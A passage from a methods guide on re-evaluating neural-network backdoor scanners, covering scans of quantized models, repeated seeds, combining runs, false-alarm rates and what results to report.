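Despite these problems, operators should scan both the FP32 model and the quantized one that people use, because a scan of the FP32 model does not establish whether the quantized one has a backdoor. Some attackers design backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the model, and a scan of the original could miss those. To keep gradients available when scanning the quantized model, operators can round the weights but compute in floating point, as Pandey and Ye did for INT4. They should then check that this stand-in gives the same predictions as the real quantized model.

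### Repeat with several seeds

A re-evaluation should vary both the seed used to train each model and the seed used to start the scanner's search. Each new training seed produces another model and so increases the sample size, whereas rescanning the same model with a new seed only shows how stable its verdict is.

Rerunning the scanner on the same models reveals verdicts that depend on chance, where the scanner flags a model on some runs and passes it on others. BackdoorBench's five-seed reruns showed how common this can be. If a scanner flags 90 of 100 backdoored models on one run and a different set of 90 on the next, the detection rate is 90% both times, although up to 20 verdicts have changed.

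The evaluators must also decide in advance how to combine the runs, and apply the same rule to backdoored and clean models. Flagging a model if any of five scans flags it will raise the detection rate, but if each scan of a clean model has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

### What to report

A useful headline result might read: "At a threshold of 2.4, fixed on separate clean models, the scanner flagged 45 of 50 backdoored models (95% CI 79% to 96%) and 3 of 50 clean ones (2% to 16%), and named the right target class in 41." This gives the detection rate at a stated false positive rate, and readers can compute their own intervals from the counts. If the original paper used a threshold of 2, the evaluators should also report the result at 2.

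The rest of the report should include:

- The overlap between the reconstructed trigger and the real one, along with the reconstruction's size and success rate. Size alone can mislead. In the TrojanZoo tests by Pang and colleagues, DeepInspect's reconstruction for BadNets had a mask size of 9.65, close to the true 9, but its overlap was only 0.25. The method for computing overlap also matters, since the same table lists an overlap of 0.06 for a DeepInspect mask of size 0.00.
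- Every setting, including the ones that papers tend to omit: the learning rate, the λ schedule, gradient updates per class, restarts, the number of clean images, the mask norm, the preprocessing, the handling of the factor 1.4826 and the software versions.
- The run time per model, with the GPU, the number of classes and any time limit. For 50 classes on an A100, *CLIP-Inspector* gives under one hour for its own scanner, against the 6 hours for Neural Cleanse.
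- The searches that never reached the success target, and the models that received no valid verdict as a result. A scan with a MAD of zero, like the INT8 one, belongs here and not among the clean verdicts.

How failed scans are counted can change the reported detection rate. If a scanner flags 40 of 50 backdoored models, passes 4 and fails to finish on 6, its detection rate is 80% if the failures count as misses and 91% if they are excluded. The 80% figure is right for an operator who would accept any model the scanner doesn't flag. An operator who would reject or rescan the unfinished models needs all three counts, for clean models as well as backdoored ones.
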